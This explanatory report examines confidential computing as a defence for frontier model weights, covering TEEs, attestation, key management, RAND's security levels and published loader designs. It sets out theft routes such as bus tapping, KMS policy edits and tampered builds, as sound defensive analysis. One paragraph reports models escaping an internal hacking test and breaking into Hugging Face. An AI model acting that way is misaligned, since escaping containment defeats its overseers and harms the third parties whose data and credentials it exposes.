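# Confidential computing as a protection for frontier model weights

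## What is confidential computing, and why apply it to model weights?

Confidential computing is a way of running a program on someone else's computer so that the computer's owner cannot read the data the program works on. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the chip and the code running on it. TEEs are usually described as protecting data such as medical records and bank data. More recently, security researchers and AI developers have proposed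 using the technique to protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day.

### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A language model produces its answers by combining the user's input with these numbers through many multiplications and additions. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Weights are commonly stored at two bytes each, so a trillion of them take up two terabytes. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, also gives a terabyte scale for frontier models, although its figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate.

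RAND singles out the weights because they are the product of so much spending. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, before counting the data and the algorithmic know-how. A rival without the weights has to assemble all of that again, while a thief with a copy needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which specifies how the weights are arranged. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Many engineers know the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. These prices are from 2024 and describe models that have long been surpassed, but the argument only requires that running a model be far cheaper than making one. The price per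 token also doesn't show that running the model takes a server full of accelerators, which is more of an obstacle to an amateur than to a company or a state.

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It cites a March 2023 news report about a Meta language model that had appeared online, and a January 2024 report in which the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model close to GPT-4 in performance. A widely publicised breach in July 2026 seems to have been of a different kind. During an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials; the article mentions no stolen frontier weights. Public reports would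 miss some thefts anyway, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the developer may never notice.

The size of the weights helps the defender a little. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not two terabytes of numbers, and a transfer that large is easier to spot. RAND adds that most work with a model does not require anyone to read the full weights. This makes them a plausible candidate for confidential computing, because hardly anyone needs to read them apart from the program that runs the model.

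### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish up to three parties involved in serving a model. The model owner trained it. The data owner, usually a customer, sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider runs the machines, and may be a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or a data centre on the customer's premises. Confidential computing can hide the prompts, the weights, or both from the other parties. Each needs its own design because prompts and weights take different paths through the system. This report is about keeping the weights secret.

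Encryption can protect weights on a disk or crossing a network, but protecting them while the model runs is harder because the chip has to multiply the actual values. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the American standards institute NIST, explains that conventional clouds encrypt data at rest and in transit, then decrypt it for processing. The decrypted weights are then in memory, where the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can access them. So can whoever administers those layers. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, notes that a cloud provider has unrestricted access to the memory of the virtual machines it hosts. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account gets the same access.

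Adding more software does not solve this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a module in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that isolates one program from the others. Anyone who controls the kernel can load a second module that disables or bypasses the first. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues more generally that a breach in any layer of a computer can undo the security of the layers above it, so the protection has to begin in the silicon.

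Homomorphic encryption would, in principle, avoid plaintext altogether, because it lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference (running a trained model). The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 comparison rated homomorphic encryption "low" on both speed and the amount of data it can handle, while a typical TEE rated medium to high on speed and medium on data. A typical homomorphic scheme also hides the data without showing that the machine performed the right calculation on it, a problem that greater speed would not solve. Trusted Platform Modules, a kind of security chip, are no substitute either, because they protect keys and sign data with them but cannot run arbitrary programs.

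### What a TEE does

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a trusted execution environment (TEE) has three properties. First, hardware prevents any software outside the TEE, even the kernel, from accessing its memory. Second, debugging features such as breakpoints, traces and performance counters are disabled inside it, so the host cannot use them to watch or alter the running program. Third, it can produce a cryptographically signed document showing that it is running the expected code and that the code has not been tampered with.

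The Confidential Computing Consortium has a different list: data confidentiality, data integrity, and code integrity. It treats attestation as an optional feature of a TEE, although its definition of confidential computing has required an attested TEE since a revision in November 2022. The stricter version is the useful one for weights, because a developer must be able to tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one before sending a decryption key to a machine in another company's building.

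A TEE protects its memory with encryption. According to ANSSI, an encryption engine works alongside the processor's memory controller, using keys that no software can read, however privileged. The engine decrypts data as it enters the processor from the memory chips and encrypts the results as they leave. The program in the TEE can therefore work on plaintext inside the processor, while an administrator who copies the contents of memory gets ciphertext. Intel's SGX does this for part of a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA do it for a whole virtual machine. The single-program kind lacked support for specialised hardware such as GPUs, which is one of the reasons manufacturers developed the virtual-machine kind. Many writers call either kind an enclave.

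In the Confidential Computing Consortium's example of attestation, the party that wants assurance, called the verifier, sends a challenge to a remote machine. The machine's trusted hardware gathers evidence about the software, typically including a measurement, which is a hash of the code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code does). The hardware signs this evidence together with the challenge. The verifier then checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and confirms that the reply contains its challenge, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

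The signature can be trusted only if the signing key is genuine and has stayed secret. Each chip's root of trust consists of a signing key and the circuitry to use it, and the manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate. The user therefore has to trust the hardware supplier instead of the machine's operator. Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) notes that these keys exist only in the TEE or the hardware and that extracting them takes considerable effort. Physical attacks have nevertheless exposed such keys.

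Attestation also doesn't show whether the expected code has flaws, so someone still has to audit it. If the approved program has a bug that writes weights into a log file, the attestation will still be valid, because the approved program is the one running.

The developer encrypts the weights and stores them separately from the attested program. As ANSSI points out, the host can read a program before it starts, so it could also read any secret inside. A key management service (KMS) holds the decryption key and, in the published designs, releases it only to a TEE that has passed attestation.

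The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly to keep a secret. In an ordinary cloud, this includes the hardware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and everything the customer runs on top. ANSSI describes confidential computing as an attempt to reduce it to the processor, its firmware and the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Secrecy would then no longer depend on millions of lines of the provider's code or the people who maintain it. The Confidential Computing Consortium has the fairly modest aim of making access to the data by the platform's owner not "economically or logically viable". It concedes that a state may judge viability differently, and it excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its scope. The protection also covers only the running program, so an attacker could still steal the weights from a careless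 backup elsewhere.

### From the processor to the accelerator

Confidential computing was designed first for the central processor (CPU), but large models run on accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, which do most of the arithmetic. In a data centre, accelerators usually have their own memory. The weights have to be moved from the CPU's side into that memory and stay there in usable form, so a TEE that covers only the CPU protects them only until they reach the accelerator.

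*SoK*, a survey of 51 accelerator TEE designs presented by Wang, Huang and colleagues in February 2026, identifies where an attacker can strike. The weights are exposed in the host's memory before the transfer, on the bus between the CPU and the accelerator, and in the accelerator's memory afterwards. An attacker can also tamper with the registers that software uses to control the accelerator, or send the whole job to an emulated accelerator and observe it there. Because of this last attack, the accelerator needs attestation as much as the CPU does.

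Some accelerators have TEE features built in, and Nvidia's H100 GPU is the example that Pattern Labs and Anthropic give. Such a chip isolates its own memory, disables its debugging features during the computation and signs its own attestations. The paper describes two ways of getting weights into it:

- With a single TEE, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The CPU forwards ciphertext that it has no means of reading, and the host's software needs no TEE at all. Plaintext weights exist only inside the accelerator, so their secrecy rests on that chip's hardware and firmware and on the code it runs.
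- With two TEEs, one on the CPU decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them across, and the accelerator decrypts them a second time. Plaintext weights now exist on both chips. A flaw in either one, or in the software inside the CPU's TEE, can expose them.

If the accelerator has no such features, or the operator does not use them, the system can attach it to the CPU's TEE as an extension. Hardware rules may ensure that only the TEE can address the accelerator, for instance by reserving certain processor cores for that purpose. Alternatively, the operator can treat an entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. This is simpler, but it brings the virtual machine's operating system and services inside the boundary, where a bug in any of them can let an attacker in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call attachment "not airtight". The weights travel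 from CPU to accelerator unencrypted, which exposes them to anyone able to tap the bus and to some side-channel attacks (which infer a secret from signs such as timing or power use). The accelerator must still isolate its memory and switch off its debugging features, and an older chip may be unable to do so.

Most designs build the protection into the accelerator. Wang and colleagues found 34 designs for separate accelerators, the kind that clouds use. Of these, 26 put the controls on the accelerator's side and five put them on the CPU's side. The remaining three, from Intel, AMD and Arm, combine the two approaches. They use a shared protocol that lets the CPU's TEE authenticate the accelerator, and they encrypt all data on the link between them. That would remove the main weakness of attachment, provided the accelerator supports the protocol. Most of this work is still research. Wang and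 colleagues mark only four of the 51 designs in their full survey as coming from industry, and they find that many of the 51 do not encrypt memory, so they cannot withstand physical attacks.

Frontier models have terabytes of weights, which have to be spread over many accelerators connected by fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover the security of these links in their paper, which treats the accelerator as one device attached to one host. A developer who follows their design therefore has to secure the links separately.

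## What do RAND's security levels ask of it?

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. It first includes confidential computing at SL4, the level meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading state agencies.

The grades are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, although it gives the number as 31 in its conclusion. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. The rest were government security staff, people from the security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

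The researchers used these interviews and published sources to list 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world. Without such evidence, they included it only if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several said they knew of cases that are not public.

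The experts then estimated the chance that a single operation by each grade of attacker would succeed with each method against an average technology company. A score of 1 means at most 20 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. For instance, training an agent to get hired by the developer scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A defence goes into the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the method the defence blocks, so a measure aimed only at planted employees would first appear at SL4.

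The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed particularly about side-channel attacks, which can extract secrets from a TEE. Confidential computing first appears in RAND's security levels at the point where the experts begin to agree less.

### Five attackers, five levels

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. The table's last column lists what RAND adds at each level under "Security During Transport and Use".

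| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's rough resources | Added for weights in transport and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | No plaintext weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Nothing |
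| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state infrastructure | "Confidential computing (when available)" |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Nothing new |

RAND words its definitions more cautiously as the attacker gets stronger. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard state operations (OC4). An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

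### Requirement or recommendation?

Confidential computing is one of about forty measures that RAND adds at SL4. In RAND's appendix, an SL4 system uses a TEE to secure the weights. RAND acknowledges that the technology was "still nascent" on GPUs in 2024 and perhaps not ready for production, but says it included the measure because of "an overwhelming consensus by experts regarding its importance".

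RAND presents each level's list as an estimated minimum, so a developer that claims SL4 must use confidential computing if its chips support it. The condition comes from the list's wording, which calls for the measure "when available." The benchmark is voluntary, and RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

SL5 includes the same measure and adds stricter protection for the weights. A developer can keep them either on a completely isolated network or in a specialised hardware module whose TEE holds both the weights and the key. RAND expected every production deployment at SL5 to use such modules, but knew of none that existed.

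Pattern Labs and Anthropic write in their overview that RAND "strongly recommends" confidential computing, when available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. But when they later discuss where to keep the decryption key, they write that RAND's levels call for keys isolated in the TEE, "effectively requiring" a key management service that runs inside it.

RAND's text supports both readings. Whether a developer must use a TEE depends on what hardware is available, so a developer with no suitable chips could leave the TEE out and still argue that it meets SL4. But if it does use a TEE, RAND lists conditions that it "should ensure" regardless of hardware, and keeping the key in an outside service does not meet SL4 as RAND wrote it. This rules out the option that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the most convenient, the cloud provider's own key service, which sits outside the TEE.

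The "when available" excuse has also become weaker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) advises practitioners to build on existing TEE hardware, and names Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Nitro and Trainium. The availability of these chips doesn't establish that any of them meets RAND's conditions.

### The three conditions

RAND attaches three conditions because confidential computing serves many purposes, and a TEE set up for another purpose may do little for weights.

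The TEE must protect against physical attacks. Without that protection, an attacker with physical access could attach instruments to the memory or the chip and read out the weights, even if no software on the machine could reach them. RAND noted, citing Nvidia's 2023 documentation, that confidential computing on GPUs had no such protection at the time, so a GPU's TEE could not fully meet the SL4 description in 2024. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so a product can satisfy its definition without meeting this requirement.

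The chip has to meet this requirement even though SL4 already requires guards on every access route and bans phones and laptops near the machines. RAND's reason is that SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. A TEE that is safe only while the guards do their job would therefore not count as one of the four layers.

The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stored only there. This protects against a thief who takes the encrypted file from storage and gets the key somewhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how that could happen with a cloud key service. Without breaking into the TEE, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and edits the key service's policy to give himself permission to decrypt them. This attack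 fails if the key has never left the TEE, because no outside service has it.

This condition is probably the hardest to meet in practice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some current TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes it difficult to run a key service inside them. They suggest a TEE that never shuts down and keeps its keys in encrypted memory, though this would create further engineering problems. A developer also has to run many copies of a popular model, and a key that may not leave one TEE can't be used by another. For its SL5 hardware module, RAND leaves open whether and how the weights should move between devices.

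The process also has a gap at the start, because a plaintext copy of the weights has existed outside a TEE unless the model was trained in one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose either training inside a TEE or hardening the training servers and destroying the plaintext copy once the encrypted one is ready.

Finally, the TEE must run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. The code may decrypt the weights, run inference and return the model's response, but it may not output the weights, the key or anything else the model did not produce. An engineer could hide a function in the program that copies the weights out of the TEE, or an intruder could alter the program while the developer is building it. The signature blocks a substituted program, and the audit is meant to catch a flaw or hidden function in the approved one.

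RAND's other SL4 measures suggest how demanding such an audit would be. RAND says that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software, and that a developer would need "a very significant effort" to secure them or build its own. It also calls for an audit of the source code in all hardware, and says GPUs and network cards are a particularly large gap. This gap matters for an accelerator's TEE because the TEE's secrecy depends partly on the chip's firmware.

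The condition on code also shows that RAND had deployed models in mind. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and installation at another organisation. A program that only runs inference suits a deployed model well but is of little use to a researcher who wants to retrain the model or examine its inner workings.

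### How SL3 protects weights without a TEE

At SL3, RAND restricts what authorised people can do with the weights. Nobody may read them directly, and every user has to go through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds:

- Functions that the security team has reviewed. A production system might accept text and return only the model's output. Researchers who fine-tune the model would get one function that runs it forward and another that returns gradients, the signals used to adjust it. The review has to be strict, because even a function that returns a single weight on request would let the caller ask for all of them in turn.
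- A server on which researchers can run any code they like, but which releases very little data. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.
- An isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND would also limit the number of people with each kind of access to 100 for the server with restricted output, 50 for the isolated network, and 20 for the ability to make copies.

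The output limit protects the weights only if it is set low enough. One of RAND's examples caps a server at 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is well under 1 percent of a one-terabyte model. Another allows each researcher a gigabyte a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts, for a total of up to 600 gigabytes a year. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would settle for a compressed copy with four bits per weight. For a one-terabyte model stored at two bytes per weight, that copy would be 250 gigabytes. Fifty colluding researchers, or one intruder with all their accounts, could remove it in five months.

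SL3's interfaces and a TEE protect against different attackers. The interfaces restrict people who have permission to use the weights, but because they are software, anyone who controls the underlying machine can bypass them. For the most critical points in an SL4 system, RAND wants protection built into specialised hardware, rather than relying on software assurances or general-purpose hardware. A TEE fits this requirement because it shuts out whoever controls the machine. It doesn't protect against a carelessly designed interface, so SL4 keeps all of SL3's restrictions and adds hardware limits on how much data can leave.

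### How experts rank it

RAND found overwhelming agreement among experts on two subjects, confidential computing and the importance of sound basic security infrastructure. The experts saw confidential computing as a "strategic next step" that would bring a major improvement and was feasible in the near term. They disagreed about the security level it belongs to. Some thought SL3's measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

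Gekker and colleagues returned to the question in July 2026 with a smaller panel. They began with five interviews and drew from them a list of about 60 possible AI security projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added to the list, and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so that a 5 would count for far more than a 4.

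Confidential computing came fourth, behind a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI, better sharing of information about threats and incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do. Its average must lie between those of the third-place project (46.0) and the fifth-place project (41.0), which on this scale means that between a third and a half of the raters gave it a 5. The exact rank is not very reliable because there were at most 14 raters. If one of them changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average would rise by more than six points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place.

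Confidential computing does not appear among the ten most cost-effective projects. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness as

importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Seven further experts estimated the effort, and two researchers counted the serious projects already under way. The formula therefore lowers a project's score for difficulty and for each group already working on it. Confidential computing is difficult and has attracted large companies, so its absence from the cost-effectiveness list is unsurprising and is little evidence of whether it works. Only two of the ten most important projects made that list, and an online collection of security resources ranked first.

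The panel chose and ranked the subjects, but individual specialists wrote the chapters, so the chapter on confidential computing does not carry the panel's authority. It describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, with several obstacles. Developers have to manage keys at scale and fit attestation into the automated systems that build and release their software. They lack tools for monitoring workloads without breaching the TEE's boundary, and they do not know how to investigate an incident when they cannot look inside the TEE. Chips from different manufacturers also lack a common attestation format.

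RAND's condition on code makes monitoring difficult. If the TEE may output only the model's response, it cannot output the diagnostic data that engineers rely on when something goes wrong.

The chapter proposes four lines of work:

- joint projects between developers and cloud providers to bring confidential inference into production
- shared standards and tools for attestation
- benchmarks of the performance cost on different hardware
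- extending protection to fine-tuning, training and research

The last of these would begin to fill the gap that RAND's inference-only wording leaves.

Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular sells red-teaming (simulated attacks), security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the authors declare that the company may profit if others adopt the recommendations. A fourth author co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. Independent reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome read the paper and these declarations.

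The recommendations singled out as matching Irregular's business cover red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships, but not confidential computing. The overlap in authorship matters more here. Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, his company wrote the 2025 design paper with Anthropic, and he and RAND's Sella Nevo both co-wrote the 2026 agenda. The three documents support one another, but because of this overlap they are not independent opinions.

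### What the developers have committed to

RAND designed its levels partly for AI companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. These policies match precautions to a model's capabilities, and many define their grades of precaution by the attackers a model should be safe from. In 2024 RAND found that the policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

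Gekker and colleagues write that leading developers have since "independently identified confidential computing as essential", but their evidence is weaker than that claim. For Google DeepMind they cite the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which they say specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. Such a framework does set out commitments, but they cite version 1.0, which cannot show what the company promises now. For OpenAI they cite a call to extend trusted computing to accelerators, and for Anthropic the design paper with Pattern Labs. Publishing either kind of document does not commit a company to running its own models that way. "Independently" is also generous, because Pattern Labs later helped to write the agenda.

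They add that developers' safety policies require stronger security, "possibly including confidential computing", for models at ASL-4 and above. ASL-4 is a grade on Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels and is separate from RAND's SL4. Because of the word "possibly", a developer could meet such a requirement without using a TEE.

RAND did not grade individual companies, so it is harder to say which of its levels the developers have reached. Many of its experts believed that plenty of organisations, including some outside AI, already had many of the measures in place, especially those from the lower levels. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and expected that doing so would take help from the national security community. Gekker and colleagues describe the confidential computing work of Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure, and of Amazon and Anthropic on AWS, as still "underway"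 in 2026. That suggests these developers had not yet fully implemented even this one item on the SL4 list.

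## How do the developers' published designs work?

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed protecting weights with confidential computing in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which lists six security measures for the computers that train and run advanced models. The first is trusted computing for accelerators. OpenAI hoped that GPUs would be able to prove cryptographically that they are genuine and unaltered. It also wanted the weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, so that someone who broke into the host or its storage would find only ciphertext. Finally, it wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for one particular chip or group of chips.

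The chip's identity matters because a thief could buy an ordinary GPU, run the approved software on it and pass any test that checks only whether the chip is genuine and the software is approved. The decrypted weights would then be inside a machine that the thief could take apart. If the developer encrypts the weights for chips it has authorised, the thief's GPU cannot decrypt them. OpenAI would use the same identities to protect prompts, by letting a customer's device encrypt a request for the specific GPUs that will answer it.

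OpenAI became interested in confidential computing because weights have to be online for a model to answer requests. Other very valuable files can be kept offline. A root certificate authority, at the top of the system used to verify websites' identities, can keep its signing key off the internet and split it among several people, and a cryptocurrency owner can keep a wallet on an unconnected device. Security chips can protect a key that is in use online, but OpenAI points out that they perform a limited range of operations.

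OpenAI did not claim to have the technology yet. It called confidential computing for GPUs "still nascent", warned that the CPU versions had had vulnerabilities, and said success was "far from given". The proposal also leaves open some questions that an engineer would need to settle early, such as who holds the decryption key and who checks the chip's proof.

OpenAI's later publications are less specific about the idea. A month after its 2024 proposal, OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), about the supercomputers on which it develops models. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, these run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the protections for weights include approval by several people, private network links and limits on outgoing traffic. None of these requires a TEE. OpenAI's *Security on the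 path to AGI* mentions "cryptographic protections" only generally. In a security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" and links to that proposal, but gives no design.

OpenAI still seems to be working on this and probably has not finished. Its job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* lists aligning new hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements" among the duties. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators.

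### From an encrypted file to a running model

In a June 2025 paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic answer many of the questions OpenAI left open. The paper is a reference design, so it describes the parts and how they fit together but does not report on a built system.

The developer first encrypts the weights, typically with envelope encryption, which uses two keys. The data encryption key encrypts the weights, and the key encryption key then encrypts, or "wraps", the data encryption key. The developer can store the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights because both are useless without the key encryption key, which stays in the key management service (KMS).

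With envelope encryption, the KMS doesn't have to process the weights. It unwraps only the data key, which is usually 32 bytes long, and the TEE uses that key to decrypt the terabytes of weights. A developer can also give each copy of a model its own data key, so that a thief who obtains one key can't decrypt the other copies.

The machine that runs the model belongs to the service provider, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control all of it except the TEE. A program on the host starts the TEE and passes messages in and out through one predefined channel, which is the TEE's only connection to the outside world.

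The TEE runs a generic loader, a program that can decrypt, load and run a model. The loader contains no secrets, because the host can read it. Even the model's architecture arrives separately, in encrypted form, so one loader can serve many different models and may rarely need to change. Infrequent changes also help security, because each new version needs a new audit and the developer must tell the KMS to accept its measurement.

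The loader obtains the weights as follows:

1. It generates a fresh pair of keys inside the TEE. It keeps the private key and places the public key in an attestation document, which the hardware signs.
2. It opens an encrypted connection to the KMS by way of the host, and sends the attestation document and the wrapped data key.
3. The KMS verifies the signature and compares the loader's measurement with the one that the developer has approved.
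4. If both checks succeed, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and returns it.
5. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.
6. The model starts answering prompts. The loader may use the weights for this purpose only and must never send them out.

The storage system holds the weights encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with a key encryption key. The KMS decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it with the loader's public key. The host may handle the encrypted weights and both encrypted copies of the data key, but it can't decrypt any of them.

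The fresh public key protects the data key from the host, which carries the messages. A dishonest host might substitute its own public key so that the KMS would encrypt the data key for the attacker, but this fails because the hardware's signature covers the public key. The host might also resend an old attestation document. The KMS could well accept it, but only the old private key could decrypt the reply, and that key never left the TEE.

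Once a loader has the data key, the KMS can't take it back, and refusing later requests doesn't affect copies of the model that are already running. A developer who discovers a flaw in the loader has to shut those copies down as well as remove the flawed version from the list of approved programs.

Protecting the prompts takes a further step. In the simpler version, the customer's encrypted connection ends at the service provider, which decrypts the prompt and passes it to the TEE. The provider can therefore read the prompts but not the weights. In the end-to-end version, the customer's software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

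### Where to keep the key

A good key management service (KMS) never gives out the key encryption key. It uses the key only for callers its policy allows, so a thief has to get past the policy instead of finding the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options: the cloud provider's own KMS, a KMS on the developer's own server, and a KMS inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, and it may already support attestations from that provider's TEEs, but it is vulnerable to the policy edit described earlier. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, set in Amazon's cloud, an attacker with the developer's administrator account adds himself to the list of those allowed to decrypt, and Amazon's key service then decrypts for him.

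The TEE works as designed throughout this attack. The attestation requirement is a setting in the cloud account, and the administrator can change it. Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights, even if the policy names only the loader. The cloud provider could bypass the policy altogether, because it operates the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS. This would help the developer trace the theft, but the log entry would appear only when the thief made his request, and logging would not block it.

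If the developer runs the KMS on its own server, perhaps with a different cloud provider or in its own building, the stolen login no longer gives access to the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". That seems too strong, since an intruder who took over the developer's KMS could presumably edit the policy too. But the intruder would have to break into a second system, and the cloud provider would no longer control the key.

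The developer also takes on work that the cloud provider would otherwise do. It has to secure a connection that now crosses an outside network, protect the keys on its server, and write the code that validates attestations. A mistake in that code could be as damaging as a bad policy, because the KMS might accept another program as the approved loader.

Running the KMS inside the TEE removes the outside connection. RAND's SL4 calls for this arrangement, which has the problems already described with storage and with running many copies. It also risks losing the model. If a developer kept the key only in the TEE's memory and destroyed the plaintext weights, a power failure would leave an encrypted file that nobody could open. To avoid this, the developer would need a second TEE with the same key or a backup elsewhere, and either would be another place to steal from.

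For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it, automatically or manually, only when a loader needs to decrypt the weights. This works because a loader needs the KMS only when it starts. An attacker with stolen credentials would have to act during one of these short connections, when staff might be watching.

The suggestion suits a model with few users and planned start times. A popular service adds machines when demand rises and replaces them when they fail, so its KMS would be online most of the time. The suggestion also works best on a server that the developer controls, because in a cloud account, an administrator who can disable a key can usually enable it again.

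### How the parties check the loader

Someone still has to audit the loader before the KMS is configured to accept it. The developer wants to know that the loader will not leak weights, and the service provider and its customers want to know that it will not leak prompts.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose two ways to let the developer and the service provider read the loader's source code. The two parties can own the code jointly and both audit it, or they can publish it as open source. Publishing it also lets customers check how it handles their prompts. Publication reveals little that the developer needs to keep secret, because the loader is generic and contains neither the weights nor the architecture.

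A binary compiled from safe source code can still be malicious, because whoever controls the build can add code that was never in the source. An attacker who breaks into the build server could insert code that copies the weights, and if the developer then approved the resulting binary, the hardware would still attest to it.

The strongest remedy that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is a fully reproducible build. One party compiles the loader and publishes the binary. The others compile the same source independently and check that they get an identical result. An attacker would then have to corrupt every party's build in the same way. The comparison has to cover every stage, from compiling the program to packing it into a container (a bundle of the program and the files it needs) and turning that into the image that the TEE loads. The build tool Bazel, for example, can produce such a build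 for Google's Confidential Space.

If the build isn't reproducible, specialists can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the binary with the source. This requires more judgement than checking whether two files are identical, so it probably gives weaker assurance. The parties can also adopt a loader from an outside organisation or open-source project that has already published such checks. They would still have to confirm that somebody had carried out those checks.

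A reproducible build doesn't reveal a problem that all the parties share. If they all use the same compromised compiler, for example, their results will match but be wrong. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference showing that build tools for Intel's SGX had been downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so someone with enough access to the network could have replaced them in transit. Their paper therefore recommends vetting the tools and starting from an empty container, to which the developer adds only the libraries that the loader needs.

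A developer that writes and builds its own loader, and wants to protect only its weights, has less need of outside auditors because it already knows what it meant the program to do. It could still benefit from building the loader on two separate systems and comparing the results, in case an intruder has tampered with one of the systems.

### Anthropic's own version

Anthropic described a variant for its own use when it announced the paper. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic calls the work "just a sketch of our research" and says it is too early to forecast specific designs or features. It also says it was already working on such a system.

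Two servers handle a customer's request in this system. The API server receives the prompt and converts it into tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The inference server then runs the model. Both need the prompt, but only the inference server needs the weights, which makes the weights easier to protect.

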